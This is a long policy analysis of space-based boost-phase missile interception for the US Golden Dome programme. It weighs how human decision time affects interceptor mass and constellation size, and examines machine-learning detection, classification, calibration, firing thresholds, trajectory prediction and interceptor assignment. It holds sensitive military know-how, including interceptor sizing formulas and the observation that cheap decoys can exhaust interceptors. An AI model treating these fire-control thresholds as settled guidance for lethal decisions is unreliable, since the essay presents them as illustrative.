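Other analysts mostly agree on how soon after launch satellites detect a missile. Williams and Dahlgren (2022), in *Boost-Phase Missile Defense*, compared two decades of studies for CSIS and found that those relying on satellites put detection of a solid-fuel missile at 30 to 32 seconds. The studies disagree more about tracking, with estimates of 5 to 15 seconds for solid-fuel missiles. Lockheed Martin writes in *Extending the Shield Upward* (2026) that warning satellites alert the network "in seconds", which is compatible with Wright's figure if the seconds are counted from when the missile clears the clouds.

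The deadline for interception is less certain, and Wright may allow the defender too much time. Lamb (2026), in *The "Golden Dome"*, gives a typical burn of 170 seconds but notes that a missile need not burn that long. From the nearest Russian base, 150 seconds of thrust would be enough to reach Seattle. With that deadline, a 30-second decision would leave at most 75 seconds for the interceptor's flight.

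Human slowness explains at most part of the 30-second delay, because waiting also provides information about the missile. Between the 30th and the 45th second, the missile moves less than 10 km, which reveals little about its type or destination. By the 75th second it has travelled about 70 km and dropped its first stage, and the timing of that separation shows whether it burns solid or liquid fuel. Wright argues that firing at 45 seconds would risk wasting one of the few interceptors within reach on a rocket that threatened nobody. A fully automatic system might save the time a person needs to read a screen and respond, but firing earlier would still mean knowing less about the target.

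### What the delay does to the satellite

The distance an interceptor can cover follows from its speed and its flying time:

d = vt − v²/(2a)

Here d is the distance from where the interceptor would have been had it stayed in orbit, v is the speed its rocket adds, t is the flying time and a is the acceleration. The first term is the distance it would cover if it had the added speed v from the start, and the second is the distance it loses while speeding up. Wright assumes an acceleration of 15 g, or 0.147 km/s².

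He applies this to 2,000 satellites spread evenly along 20 near-polar orbits, 300 km up. For complete coverage down to a latitude of 25 degrees, which takes in southern China and Iran, each interceptor has to reach about 500 km sideways and drop 100 km, because the missile's motors stop at about 200 km. The straight-line distance is about 510 km. With 130 seconds to fly, an interceptor needs a speed of 4.4 km/s, which would cover 572 km, less 66 km lost in acceleration. With 100 seconds, it needs 6.6 km/s.

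That is half as much speed again, but the satellite becomes nearly three times as heavy, because a rocket has to lift the propellant that it will burn later. For a two-stage rocket, Wright's assumptions give

interceptor mass = 95 kg / (1.1 × e^(−v/5.5) − 0.1)²

where 95 kg is the homing vehicle with its fuel, 5.5 km/s is twice the speed of the rocket's exhaust (once for each stage), and the 0.1 and 1.1 allow for fuel tanks. The carrier adds another 40%. Wright works out the cases with no decision time and with 30 seconds. The two in between are not in his paper but follow from his equations.

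| Decision time | Flying time | Speed needed | Satellite mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 130 s | 4.4 km/s | 855 kg |
| 10 s (calculated from Wright's equations) | 120 s | 4.9 km/s | about 1,100 kg |
| 20 s (calculated from Wright's equations) | 110 s | 5.6 km/s | about 1,500 kg |
| 30 s | 100 s | 6.6 km/s | 2,490 kg |

The first ten seconds add about 250 kg to each satellite and the last ten add nearly 1,000 kg. A short pause for a human veto therefore adds much less mass than its proportional share of the 30-second figure.

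The whole constellation would weigh about 1,700 tonnes with no decision time and 5,000 tonnes with 30 seconds. Stein and colleagues use the commercial price of a Falcon 9 launch, about $4,200 per kilogram. At that price, launching the constellation would cost about $7 billion with no decision time, $9 billion with 10 seconds and $21 billion with 30. The defender would pay again roughly every five years, as satellites fell out of orbit or failed. The heavier satellites would also cost more to build.

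These results depend on how the satellites are arranged. Booz Allen's original plan for its Brilliant Swarms also had 2,000 satellites, but in groups of five, so that several interceptors could meet a salvo from one place. The groups would be 2,100 km apart along each orbit, and each interceptor would have to cover 955 km. With no decision time, it would need a speed of 9.9 km/s and a satellite of nearly 20 tonnes. With 30 seconds of decision time, no rocket accelerating at 15 g could reach the edge of the covered area, however large it was, because it would cover only 735 km in its 100 seconds of flight. By the same formula, an interceptor could reach the edge only if the decision took no more than about 16 seconds. A rocket with more acceleration would go farther, but it would burn out sooner and could not correct course after that, so the homing vehicle would need more steering fuel.

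Wright objects that the homing vehicle alone would weigh more than Booz Allen's 40 to 80 kg satellites. He estimates about 14.5 kg for the side thrusters and their plumbing, 6.6 kg for sensors, and 9.5 kg for the computer, battery, frame and navigation unit. These parts total about 30 kg, and the fuel to change the vehicle's velocity by 2.5 km/s on the way to the target brings it to 95 kg. He also considers a satellite three times as heavy as Booz Allen's upper figure. In the evenly spaced constellation, with no time allowed for a decision, such satellites would cover less than a quarter of the sky at 45 degrees latitude, and closing the gaps would take about 14,000 of them.

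Booz Allen may have a lighter design than Wright assumes. It told him that details could change, and he used the lightest suitable thrusters he could find on the commercial market. But the masses in the table scale with the mass of the homing vehicle. If engineers halved it, the satellites would weigh about 430 kg with no decision time and 1,250 kg with 30 seconds, still several times more than Booz Allen's. The ratio between the two cases would not change, so the proportional increase in mass from adding decision time is one of the firmer results in the analysis. The company also assumed that boost and the moments just after it would last about five minutes, or seven to eight for a North Korean missile. Against a missile that slow, decision time would add far less mass.

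### Paying with numbers instead of weight

Wright fixes the number of satellites and lets their mass increase. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) instead fixes the interceptor's speed and increases the number of satellites. It does this for two North Korean missiles: the liquid-fuel Hwasong-15, which burns for 289 seconds, and the newer solid-fuel Hwasong-18, which burns for about 170.

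| Attack | Interceptors needed, no decision time | Interceptors needed, 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

Allowing 30 seconds for a decision raises the number of interceptors needed by a quarter against the slow missile and more than doubles it against the fast one, because the number varies inversely with the square of an interceptor's reach. The study assumes an interceptor speed of 4 km/s and an acceleration of 10 g. If the last useful moment for an intercept is 165 seconds after launch, the distance formula gives a reach of about 400 km with no decision time and 280 km with 30 seconds. Squaring the ratio of these distances predicts a doubling, close to the study's result.

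Lamb, who chaired the group behind that study, now estimates that defending against a single solid-fuel missile would take 4,000 interceptors and defending against ten would take 40,000, slightly more than the study found. Like the study, he assumes 30 seconds to assess the situation and one interceptor fired at each missile. His figures are probably higher because they cover the continental United States, while the 2025 figures left out Alaska and the northernmost cities of the other states. The two estimates come from largely the same people and methods, so neither independently confirms the other.

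Ten missiles need ten times as many interceptors only if they are launched almost together. The satellites' motion brings fresh interceptors over the launch site within about 200 seconds, so an attack spread over half an hour would amount to a series of single launches. An attacker therefore has good reason to launch the missiles together. Ten is a plausible number, since War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* puts a limited coercive strike by Russia or China at about a dozen missiles and a future North Korean attack at 20.

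Most of the assumptions behind these figures favour the defender, including that no interceptor fails and no countermeasure works. However, satellites crowd together near the highest latitude they pass over, so a planner who chose orbits that reach just above the latitude of the expected interceptions could reduce the number of interceptors needed by up to half. The American Physical Society doubts that the full reduction is attainable, because the interception points would be spread over a wide band.

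The role of release time is clearest in the FPRI model by Stein, Lewis and Lair. They subtract release time from the missile's burn time to get the intercept window, then multiply the window by the interceptor's speed to get its reach. They divide the area the constellation has to patrol by the area within reach to get the ratio of all interceptors to those within range. Doubling the window therefore cuts the constellation to about a quarter.

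They try three release times, each with a different basis:

- 45 seconds is the American Physical Society's figure from 2003 for a solid-fuel missile.
- 30 seconds comes from Gregory Canavan, one of the advocates of Brilliant Pebbles, who argued in 2003 that the next generation of infrared satellites would be quick and sensitive enough.
- 15 seconds assumes a breakthrough in sensing together with highly automated command and control.

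Against a missile that burns for 100 seconds, they find that going from the shortest to the longest decision time in this range roughly doubles the size of the constellation needed. In their example, defending against a handful of North Korean missiles takes over 5,000 interceptors with a decision time of 30 seconds. By that rule, it would take about a third fewer at 15 seconds and 60% more, or over 8,000, at 45 seconds.

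Stein and colleagues warn that a 15-second release time leaves "functionally no decision time" and could lead to interceptors being fired at peaceful space launches or research rockets. Unless sensors improve a great deal, none of their three cases includes time for a person to decide, because in Wright's timeline the defence has no firing solution until the 45th second. Adding 30 seconds for a human decision would make the release time 75 seconds. Against the fast-burning missile in Stein and colleagues' model, this would cut the window from 70 seconds to 25, and the number of interceptors needed would rise nearly eightfold, to around 40,000. Even that figure is too low, because the model assumes interceptors reach full speed instantly. At 15 g, an interceptor would take 27 seconds to reach 4 km/s.

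CBO does not state the release time behind its constellation of 7,800 satellites, but Stein and colleagues could match its results only with a time of around 15 seconds. If they are right, the most widely quoted official cost estimate for Golden Dome is for a system that allows no time for a human decision, and a version with human approval would cost more.

### A setting cannot add propellant

According to Gopalaswamy and Dant, Guetlein has said that Golden Dome can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and move towards automation as the threat grows. If engineers size the constellation for immediate fire, requiring human approval leaves gaps in its coverage. Operators could change the approval setting in a moment, but they could not close those gaps by adding propellant to satellites already in orbit or moving them closer together.

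Wright does not work out this case, but the size of the gaps follows from his equations. Suppose the Pentagon launches his evenly spaced constellation of 855 kg satellites, which covers everything above 25 degrees latitude if the interceptors fire immediately. If they wait 30 seconds, each reaches about 370 km instead of 510 km. The constellation then covers about 71% of the sky at 25 degrees and about 84% at 40 degrees, near the latitude of North Korea's missiles and China's silo fields. If they wait ten seconds, it covers 91% at 25 degrees and everything at 40 degrees.

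Near-polar orbits draw closer together towards the poles, so a constellation large enough to cover southern China has spare interceptors farther north. By the same calculation, it would allow about 15 seconds of decision time at 40 degrees and about 35 seconds at 55 degrees, the latitude of one of the silo fields for Russia's heavy missiles. These figures assume a single missile and three-minute burns. A salvo would soon use up the spare coverage, and orbits at a lower inclination would have their spare coverage at other latitudes. Still, the figures suggest that a single worldwide rule on decision time would waste time that the constellation already provides at some latitudes.

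Wright argues that partial coverage is in practice no coverage, because an attacker can track the satellites and launch through a gap. That is true of a planned attack, but not of an accidental launch or an unauthorised one by a crew that had not checked the satellites' positions, which are among the dangers a peacetime shield would be meant to guard against. A constellation that waited for human approval and intercepted four out of five such missiles would have some value. Switching to automatic fire in a crisis would close the gaps against a planned attack, but a crisis is also when a mistaken shot would do the most harm.

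### Whether better tracking buys time

According to Wright, presenters at Booz Allen's March 2025 press conference appeared to argue that "advanced tracking" using AI would let the interceptors set off very early. AI might save seconds in three places, and its prospects differ greatly between them.

Software can do little about the first 30 seconds, because a better algorithm can pick out a fainter signal but cannot recover one that clouds have blocked. Williams and Dahlgren report estimates that a radar on an aircraft could detect a missile 10 to 15 seconds sooner than a satellite, whatever the weather. However, its range against a solid-fuel missile would be about 650 km, so it would work better against launches from North Korea than from silos deep inside China or Russia.

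There is more room to shorten tracking. If it took five seconds instead of 15, as the most optimistic study holds, the first firing solution would come at 35 seconds. Williams and Dahlgren think that gains in infrared resolution and image processing since 2012 could shorten the delays. The American Physical Society also says that machine learning and more widely distributed sensors might help, but calls the improvement "as-yet-unquantified". Part of the difficulty is that the missile climbs almost vertically at first. CBO once calculated that its model missile would have moved only 0.6 km towards its target after 30 seconds. A satellite with a resolution coarser than that cannot tell which way the missile is heading, and no algorithm can detect a turn before the missile makes it.

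The third possibility is to fire on a rough prediction and correct it in flight. The claim is weakest here, because the homing vehicle needs more steering fuel to correct the error. According to Wright's equations, firing ten seconds earlier, at 35 seconds, would reduce the satellite's 855 kg mass by about 130 kg. But if the poorer prediction made the homing vehicle carry fuel for another 0.3 km/s of steering, the added mass would cancel that reduction. Used early in the flight, that much steering shifts the vehicle by only about 30 km at the meeting point, and the missile still has well over two minutes to accelerate and turn. A 2012 study by the National Academies found that committing an interceptor before the standard times, 45 seconds for solid-fuel missiles and 65 for liquid-fuel ones, would be counterproductive. Defenders could also send several interceptors to cover the possible paths,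 but each extra one has to be in range, so the constellation would have to grow again.

Time saved by faster automation in the early steps could be used for a human decision instead of earlier firing. If better sensors and software produced a firing solution at 35 seconds, the defence could still release the interceptor at 45 and give a person the ten seconds between to decide, without adding mass. That person would have little information to go on, since the missile's destination would be no clearer at 45 seconds than it is with slower automation.

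### Faster and slower missiles

All of this assumes that opponents keep the missiles they have. By the earlier estimates, an attacker could shorten the burn to 100 seconds with little loss of payload, which would remove far more time than automation can save. The deadline for a hit would move to about 95 seconds after launch. An interceptor that leaves at 45 seconds would then have 50 seconds, in which it could cover at most 184 km at 15 g. With 30 seconds of decision time, it would cover less than 30 km. A missile that burns out so early also does so at a lower altitude, and may never come within 184 km of a satellite 300 km up while its motors are running.

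Wright cites Pentagon studies that found burns of under a minute feasible. On his timeline, the motors would then stop within 15 seconds of the first firing solution. A faster missile also clears the clouds sooner, so the defender would detect it earlier. That might recover several seconds, far less than the minute or more that the shorter burn removes.

Fully automatic fire would thus counter missiles that burn for around three minutes, as most solid-fuel missiles now in service do. How long those remain the threat depends on budgets and factories in other countries. The American Physical Society expects that the United States would need a decade or more to design and build a large constellation, and a similar time to improve it greatly. An opponent could watch the constellation being built and order its next generation of missiles accordingly.

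A pause for a human decision is more practical against liquid-fuel missiles. In Booz Allen's grouped constellation, a satellite designed to intercept missiles with a five-minute burn would weigh 780 kg with no decision time and 1,030 kg with 30 seconds. The rules might therefore give officers longer to decide on slow-burning missiles. But the end of the first stage, which confirms the fuel type, comes at about the time a 30-second decision would already be over. Before that, the system would have to infer the fuel type from the launch site and the first part of the climb. That inference would be fairly safe for a known silo but much less so for a mobile launcher.

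### Waiting until the motors stop

Another way to gain time is to accept a later hit. Wright calculates that if the interceptor could strike up to 30 seconds after burnout, each satellite in the evenly spaced constellation would weigh 745 kg with 30 seconds of decision time. That is lighter than a satellite that must fire at once and hit during boost. But after burnout the warheads are already moving fast enough to reach the United States. A hit on the section that carries them might spoil their aim or prevent the release of some, but it would not make them fall short. A Pentagon advisory board examined a dozen missiles in 2011 and found that they could start releasing objects within 10 to 20 seconds of burnout. The board set 100 seconds after burnout as the outer limit for a useful early interception, but Stein and colleagues note that in many cases this would be too late.

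In midcourse, lack of time no longer rules out human approval. The defence can calculate the coasting warhead's path accurately, so an officer could see roughly where it would land before deciding. It is also much easier to judge whether a launch is an attack than it was at 45 seconds.

Choosing what to shoot is harder in midcourse because the missile has released its decoys. Putting the interceptors in orbit does not solve this problem, and Wright argues that it may make it worse. An orbital interceptor that strikes early in midcourse gives the sensors less time to study the objects than a ground-based interceptor would later on. Waiting longer would help both the sensors and the officer, but only until it was too late for any interceptor to reach the target. A failed boost-phase defence could also make the warhead harder to identify if it broke up the rocket but left the warhead intact,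 travelling among the debris.

Wright concludes that satellites as light as Booz Allen's could at best attack objects in midcourse. The programme is under heavy pressure to make its interceptors cheap. If the Pentagon therefore buys light ones, it will have minutes rather than seconds to approve a shot at a single missile. A large salvo could still overwhelm a crew, but the shortage of time that Biltgen and others cite would no longer justify automatic fire against a small attack.

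## What machine-learning fire control has to get right

Firing sooner helps only if the software correctly identifies the target and predicts where it will be. Machine learning could help with every task from detecting the launch to steering the homing vehicle into the missile, but the consequences of a mistake vary widely between tasks. Mispredicting the missile's path wastes an interceptor, while mistaking a satellite launcher for a missile could lead the system to destroy another country's rocket.

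### Detecting the launch

Detection software usually removes the steady background from each infrared image, then applies rules on brightness and motion. A learned detector might pick out a faint plume at a cloud's edge that a fixed threshold would miss, or reject a glint of sunlight that the threshold would accept.

Any detector set to miss fewer launches will issue more false reports. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, summarises a 2011 instruction on missile warning from US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces. The instruction lists aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites as possible sources of confusion. It describes the balance between catching launches and issuing false reports as "adjustable", but no adjustment can eliminate false reports. With better software, the defence could detect launches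 earlier without more false reports.

A false detection is seldom dangerous by itself, because the system can usually identify the error from the next few images. If the system fails to detect a missile, it loses the chance to intercept it during the boost phase, although ground-based interceptors may get a chance later. Machine-learning software is therefore fairly safe to use for detection, as long as the system waits for the next few images.

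Under its procedures, Strategic Command looks for confirmation of a nuclear attack warning from both infrared satellites and radar, because few things other than a missile would look like one to both. Boost-phase fire control would have to do without the radar confirmation. A missile 200 km up, roughly where its motors stop, is above the horizon only for a radar within about 1,600 km, and the large American warning radars in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and England are all farther than that from the silos of Russia, China and North Korea. A second infrared satellite would not be a substitute for radar, because an unfamiliar rocket would look much the same to both satellites.

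### Telling an attack from other launches

In his master's thesis at the Polytechnic University of Milan, *Launch Operations for Direct Ascent Trajectory and Re-entry vehicles*, López García (2026) points out that ballistic missiles, anti-satellite weapons and some satellite launchers can move in much the same way during boost. He argues that existing warning methods often prioritise detecting an object over identifying it.

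López García simulated many launches of each kind, varying the vehicle and its guidance, and stored the paths in a catalogue. His classifier uses k-nearest neighbours, which finds the few stored paths most like a new track and chooses the most common type among them. He also added simulated sensor noise to test how much it degraded the results. The method is easier to audit than a neural network because an investigator can look up which stored launches determined the result. But in its basic form it assigns a known type even to a rocket unlike anything in the catalogue, and this catalogue contains only simulated paths.

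As the burn goes on, a satellite launcher eventually has to turn almost level to reach orbital speed, while an intercontinental missile usually keeps climbing more steeply. Baradaran (2025), in *Advanced Prediction of Hypersonic Missile Trajectories with CNN-LSTM-GRU Architectures*, describes earlier software by Bartusiak and colleagues that identified glide vehicles and warheads more accurately as time since lift-off increased. He considers this a serious weakness for a defence that has to identify a missile early. The weakness would be greatest at 45 seconds, the earliest an interceptor could be launched.

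Advance notice may be better evidence of what a launch is than its track. Strategic Command's instruction sorts planned American and cooperative launches by whether its sensors are likely to see them. Engineers could write a fixed rule that holds fire when a launch matches its announced site and time. An attacker could abuse such a rule by announcing a space launch and firing a missile instead, but only from a site where a space launch was plausible, and a large attack would be hard to hide this way.

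An attacker can also mix decoy boosters, which are cheap rockets without warheads, into a salvo. Wright argues that the defence could not tell them from real missiles by the time it had to commit its interceptors. If a decoy has the same motor and flies the same path as a real missile, the satellites receive the same signal from both, and no amount of training would let software tell them apart. A less faithful decoy might differ in brightness or acceleration, and a learned classifier could well detect this better than a fixed rule. The attacker would then have to spend more on each decoy to make it convincing.

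Training data may be the hardest thing to obtain. No country has fired an intercontinental missile at another, so examples of attacks must come from tests and simulations. Forecast International doubts that enough suitable data exist, even in classified archives, and warns that models trained on synthetic data tend to be brittle in open-ended situations. A network might learn to recognise a test range or a quirk of the simulator and still score well on examples from the same source. A difference between the training data and the data a system meets in use is called distribution shift, and it would be most likely to matter on the first day of a war.

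### What a probability has to mean

Forecast International says a threat-identification model must supply, among other things, a confidence rating, "say, a simple percentage". An officer can use that percentage only if it is calibrated, meaning that of all the launches the software rates as 90% likely to be attacks, about 90% are. Evaluators can check calibration by grouping past cases with similar ratings and counting how many in each group were attacks.

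Fire-control software has to be well calibrated and also distinguish attacks from other launches. If one launch in 10,000 is an attack, software that gives every launch a 0.01% chance of being one is perfectly calibrated but useless. Many classifiers that make such distinctions well are overconfident. They report 99% confidence for groups of cases in which they are right much less often.

The rating also depends on how common attacks are, which is called the base rate. Suppose that one launch in 10,000 is hostile, and that a hypothetical system detects 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless launches. Over 10,000 launches, it will almost certainly raise the alarm for the one attack, but it will also raise about ten false alarms. Only about 9% of its alarms will therefore be correct, despite its low error rate on harmless launches.

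The same software does far better when attacks are more likely:

| Share of launches that are attacks (illustrative) | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% |

The sensors and software are the same in every row. An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 990 (99% divided by 0.1%), so the odds after the alarm depend on the odds before it. Engineers often train classifiers on similar numbers of attacks and non-attacks, because a set with one attack in 10,000 would contain too few attacks to learn from. Unless they correct the output afterwards, the software will report a probability of attack near 99.9% for peacetime alarms that are right 9% of the time.

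A warning system could plausibly detect ten thousand launches in a year. Hayes cites a figure of six to 20 missiles in an uneventful shift at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, which operates the infrared warning satellites. With two shifts a day, that would be roughly 4,000 to 15,000 a year, and a regional war can add hundreds in a day. Most of these are presumably short-range weapons whose launch site and direction would soon rule them out as threats to America. Even so, the figures suggest that an error rate of 0.1% would be too high for a system that fired on its own alarms all year round.

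For 99% of alarms to be right at the peacetime base rate, the software could misread only about one harmless launch in a million. An independent second check with the same error rates would achieve much the same, because it would again multiply the odds that an alarm is real by 990. Independence is hard to achieve, however, because a second network running on the same infrared data would catch some errors but might misjudge a new type of space rocket for the same reason as the first. Radar would be a better check if it could detect the missile in time.

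A commander would therefore need more than one percentage. The display should separate the assumed base rate from the strength of the sensor evidence, so that she could see whether a high figure came from the rocket's behaviour or from a recent change to the base-rate setting. It should also show where the missile could land and warn her if the launch resembles nothing in the training data. She would also want to know how much the estimate is likely to improve in the next ten seconds. If it is 60%, waiting makes much more sense when staging is about to resolve the uncertainty than when no new evidence is coming.

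### Choosing when to fire

Even a perfectly calibrated probability does not determine whether to shoot. That depends on how bad the two possible mistakes are. Let p be the probability that a launch is an attack, and let R be how many times worse a missed attack is than a wrongful engagement. If an interceptor always hits, holding fire has an expected loss of pR and firing has an expected loss of 1 − p. Firing therefore gives the smaller expected loss when

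p > 1 / (1 + R)

If missing an attack is 1,000 times worse than shooting down a harmless rocket, the threshold for firing is about a 0.1% probability of attack. The system should then fire at a rocket that is 99.8% likely to be harmless. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If the interceptor hits only 70% of the time, the 0.1% threshold rises to 0.14%, because firing prevents less of the loss.

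With a ratio of 1,000, the software in the peacetime example should fire at every alarm, since the 9% chance that an alarm is a real attack is far above the 0.1% threshold. Ten of its eleven shots would be at harmless rockets. If attacks and harmless launches are equally likely, the software still misses 1% of attacks, so a launch it classifies as harmless has about a 1% chance of being an attack, ten times the threshold. Minimising expected loss would then mean firing at every launch, including those the software had cleared.

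The arithmetic is correct, so anyone who finds these results unacceptable has to reject one of the inputs, most obviously the ratio of 1,000. That ratio should reflect how the other country might respond, as well as direct deaths. On direct deaths alone, 1,000 may seem far too low, because a warhead on a city could kill hundreds of thousands of people and destroying an unmanned satellite launcher would kill nobody. But suppose, again for illustration, that one wrongful engagement in a hundred led to a war a hundred times worse than the missed missile. A wrongful engagement would then be about as bad on average as a missed attack, and the threshold would rise from 0.1% to about 50%. A missed attack could also lead to a larger war, so both sides of the ratio should include escalation, though nobody can estimate either chance well.

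Strategic Command already makes different trade-offs for different kinds of warning. Hayes explains that for short-range missiles aimed at American forces abroad, commanders use what they call "assured" warning, accepting more false reports in return for speed. For strategic warning, the instruction leaves "little room for error". Neither policy suits orbital interceptors well, because they would have even less time than the regional commands and a mistake could have strategic consequences. Crews can also cancel the reports that the instruction covers, but they could not undo a collision.

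There is no public account of who would set the ratio between the penalties for a missed missile and a wrongful engagement in Golden Dome. If officials leave it open, engineers will set it, perhaps without noticing, because training a classifier requires them to specify how heavily to penalise each kind of error. Penalising all errors equally also sets a ratio. A missile defence agency would have reason to choose a low threshold for firing, since others would blame it for a missile that got through, while diplomats and perhaps other armed forces would deal with the consequences of a wrongful engagement. Because the ratio is a judgement about national risk, someone responsible for both outcomes should set it.

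Designers could reduce the conflict by separating the decision to release an interceptor from the decision to let it hit the target. A homing vehicle that receives fresh tracking data in flight could, in principle, also receive an order to miss. The threshold for release could then be low, since a mistaken release would waste only an interceptor, and the threshold for collision could be much higher. The software would have another minute or more to gather evidence. But the system would depend on a radio link that an enemy might jam, and the other country might treat the approaching interceptor as an attack before it turned away.

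### Predicting a missile that is still accelerating

While the motors burn, the missile's path depends on its thrust, its steering and when each stage drops away, none of which the defender knows exactly. The classical tracking method assumes a typical thrust and rate of turn, predicts the missile's next position, compares the prediction with the next measurement and corrects the estimate. Machine-learning software could recognise how a particular kind of missile usually behaves and predict its next turn.

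Two papers from the Harbin Institute of Technology in China combine learning with physics to predict a missile's path. In *Trajectory prediction algorithm of ballistic missile driven by data and knowledge* (2025), a neural network uses the missile's current state to estimate coefficients that describe how its path is bending. Equations of motion then use those coefficients to calculate the missile's next state. *Trajectory Prediction Algorithm of Missile Based on Physics-Augmented Deep Learning* (2026) uses a more elaborate network that detects patterns over time. Keeping the equations should prevent physically impossible predictions. But each predicted state becomes the input for the next step, so small errors can grow over a prediction of a minute or two.

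Both papers report high precision in boost, but only in simulation. The 2025 network was trained on simulated boosts in "typical scenarios", which an attacker has good reason to avoid. The choice of simulated missile also matters. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory prediction of boost-phase ballistic missile based on LSTM*, simulated boosts that lasted 70 to 110 seconds and ended at an altitude of 70 to 90 km. The missile in Wright's analysis burns for 180 seconds and reaches about 200 km, so a network trained on the 2022 simulations would have no training data for the second half of its climb.

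Other recent work is about flight after boost. Baradaran trained a combination of three kinds of neural network on simulated hypersonic glides that begin at 80 km, at 5.1 km/s, after the rocket has finished. That could help with the glide vehicles that the Space Force also wants to intercept, but it is little evidence of how such a network would perform during boost. *MSCNN-BiLSTM-AM* (2025), also on hypersonic vehicles, reports good performance under "extreme conditions" in which 7% of the data were outliers and 8% were missing. Those conditions are fairly mild for a war, in which cloud or jamming could remove every measurement for several seconds. That is harder to cope with than losing 8% of them.

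Fire control also needs an estimate of how wrong each prediction might be. Tracking software usually expresses this as a region around the predicted position, with a stated probability that the missile is inside it. The estimate is calibrated if the missile is inside the region as often as that probability implies. Classical methods can achieve this under the right conditions. Yeddanapudi and Bar-Shalom's *Trajectory prediction for ballistic missiles* (1997) found that its calculated uncertainty was consistent with the actual errors in repeated random simulations with one and two sensors. An average error over many flights, such as the one in *MSCNN-BiLSTM-AM*, cannot replace this because it does not show how uncertain a particular prediction is.

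If a missile manoeuvres in a way that the tracking software does not allow for, the software's prediction can be both wrong and overconfident, placing the missile in a small region that it will not enter. Wright adds that evasive turns can use up the interceptor's steering fuel even if the tracking keeps up. Later corrections require a larger change in velocity. Correcting an error of 10 km takes about 0.1 km/s with 100 seconds to go, and about 0.5 km/s with 20 seconds to go. Wright's homing vehicle has 2.5 km/s for all its manoeuvres, so a large enough error, or a turn late enough in the flight, puts the missile out of reach.

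### Assigning the interceptors

Engineers have studied how to share out interceptors among missiles for decades, and call it the weapon-target assignment problem. In its basic form, the aim is to

minimise Σᵢ Vᵢ Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Here Vᵢ is the damage that missile i would do if it got through, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that interceptor j would destroy it. The variable xᵢⱼ is 1 if interceptor j is sent after missile i and 0 otherwise, and each interceptor can be sent after only one missile. The product is the chance that every interceptor sent after missile i misses.

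Suppose there are two equally valuable missiles, A and B, and three interceptors that each have a 0.7 chance of hitting either. Sending two interceptors after A and one after B gives an expected leakage of 0.3² + 0.3 = 0.39 missiles. Sending all three after A gives 0.3³ + 1, or about 1.03. The third shot at A reduces expected leakage by only 0.06, compared with 0.7 for a first shot at B.

This suggests a simple method of making the assignment that removes the most expected damage, then the next best, and so on. It works well in this example but can fail when interceptors differ, as they would in orbit. Suppose there are only two interceptors. The first has a 0.7 chance of stopping A or a 0.6 chance of stopping B, and the second can reach only A, with a 0.65 chance of stopping it. The simple method sends both after A, so about 1.1 missiles get through on average. Sending the first after B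 and the second after A reduces that to 0.75.

Finding the best plan becomes very hard as the numbers of missiles and interceptors grow. If each of 20 interceptors can either target any of ten missiles or hold fire, there are about 7 × 10²⁰ possible plans. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), which applies a large language model to the problem, adds that the target's future motion is uncertain and that the best assignment depends on how each interceptor would be guided. The values of pᵢⱼ therefore come from an uncertain path prediction and change while the software is calculating.

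The satellites could also work out the assignment among themselves. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which each platform bids according to how much its weapon would reduce the expected damage. The platforms pass bids to their neighbours, settle conflicts, and accept several compatible bids at once. They need no central computer and don't have to know what weapons the others carry. In simulations, the method produced better assignments with less communication than the two alternatives the researchers tested. It might suit a constellation that could lose its ground link, although an enemy could also jam the links between satellites.

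No part of this method requires machine learning. Programmers can write the objective down, and evaluators can compare an answer with the best possible one in small cases. An approximate answer that arrives in time is usually good enough, especially as only a few interceptors would be within reach of any launch. Wrong inputs are a greater danger. If the true chance of a hit were 0.35 instead of 0.7, the two-one split would let through about 1.07 missiles on average instead of 0.39. The formula also assumes that interceptors miss independently. If both shots at A relied on the same faulty track and always missed together, the second would add nothing, and an average of 0.6 missiles would get through even with a hit chance of 0.7.

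Now suppose B has only a 20% chance of being real, so its expected value falls from 1 to 0.2. Firing two interceptors at A and one at B leaves an expected value of 0.09 + 0.06 = 0.15, while firing all three at A leaves about 0.23, so the software should still fire one at B. The same is true whenever B has more than about a 9% chance of being real, which means a decoy booster can use up an interceptor without being very convincing.

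Holding the third interceptor for a later missile might be better than either plan. Mammadov and colleagues allow for this by adding a penalty for each weapon used. The shot at B removes 0.14 of expected damage, so the interceptor should stay in orbit if saving it is expected to prevent more damage than that later. Gopalaswamy and Dant point out that some missiles could also be left to later layers of the defence, which would lower the value of shooting at them now.

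The formula has no term for wrongful engagement. If B might be a research rocket rather than a decoy sent with an attack, shooting at it could do harm that neither B's value nor the interceptor's cost includes. Designers have to add that harm to the calculation or exclude doubtful launches until they pass the firing threshold. Otherwise, having an interceptor to spare would be enough reason to shoot.

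### Hitting the missile inside its plume

The homing vehicle shifts its aim from the plume to the rocket body, but the plume gives only the body's approximate position because the offset between them changes with altitude, thrust and viewing angle. Wright expects the vehicle to carry a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, to help locate the body. A machine-learning model could also help by estimating the body's position from the plume's shape in images.

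Recording real exhaust plumes requires a rocket launch and a sensor in the right place. The Missile Defense Agency used its NFIRE satellite to observe a modified Minuteman II booster launched from California. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Research Sat Tracks Minuteman Booster* reports that the purpose was to better understand exhaust plumes and how they differ from the rocket body. Such recordings are more valuable than simulated plumes, but they show an American rocket, and an opponent's motors may burn differently.

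There is little time to correct a wrong aim point. Wright assumes thrusters that can accelerate the vehicle sideways at 15 g, which moves it about 74 metres in one second, 18 metres in half a second and 0.7 metres in a tenth of a second. If the software is still aiming at the plume with a tenth of a second left, the vehicle will miss. The case for full automation is stronger here than at any earlier stage, because no human could help and an error wastes the interceptor without creating a new danger for anyone outside the target.

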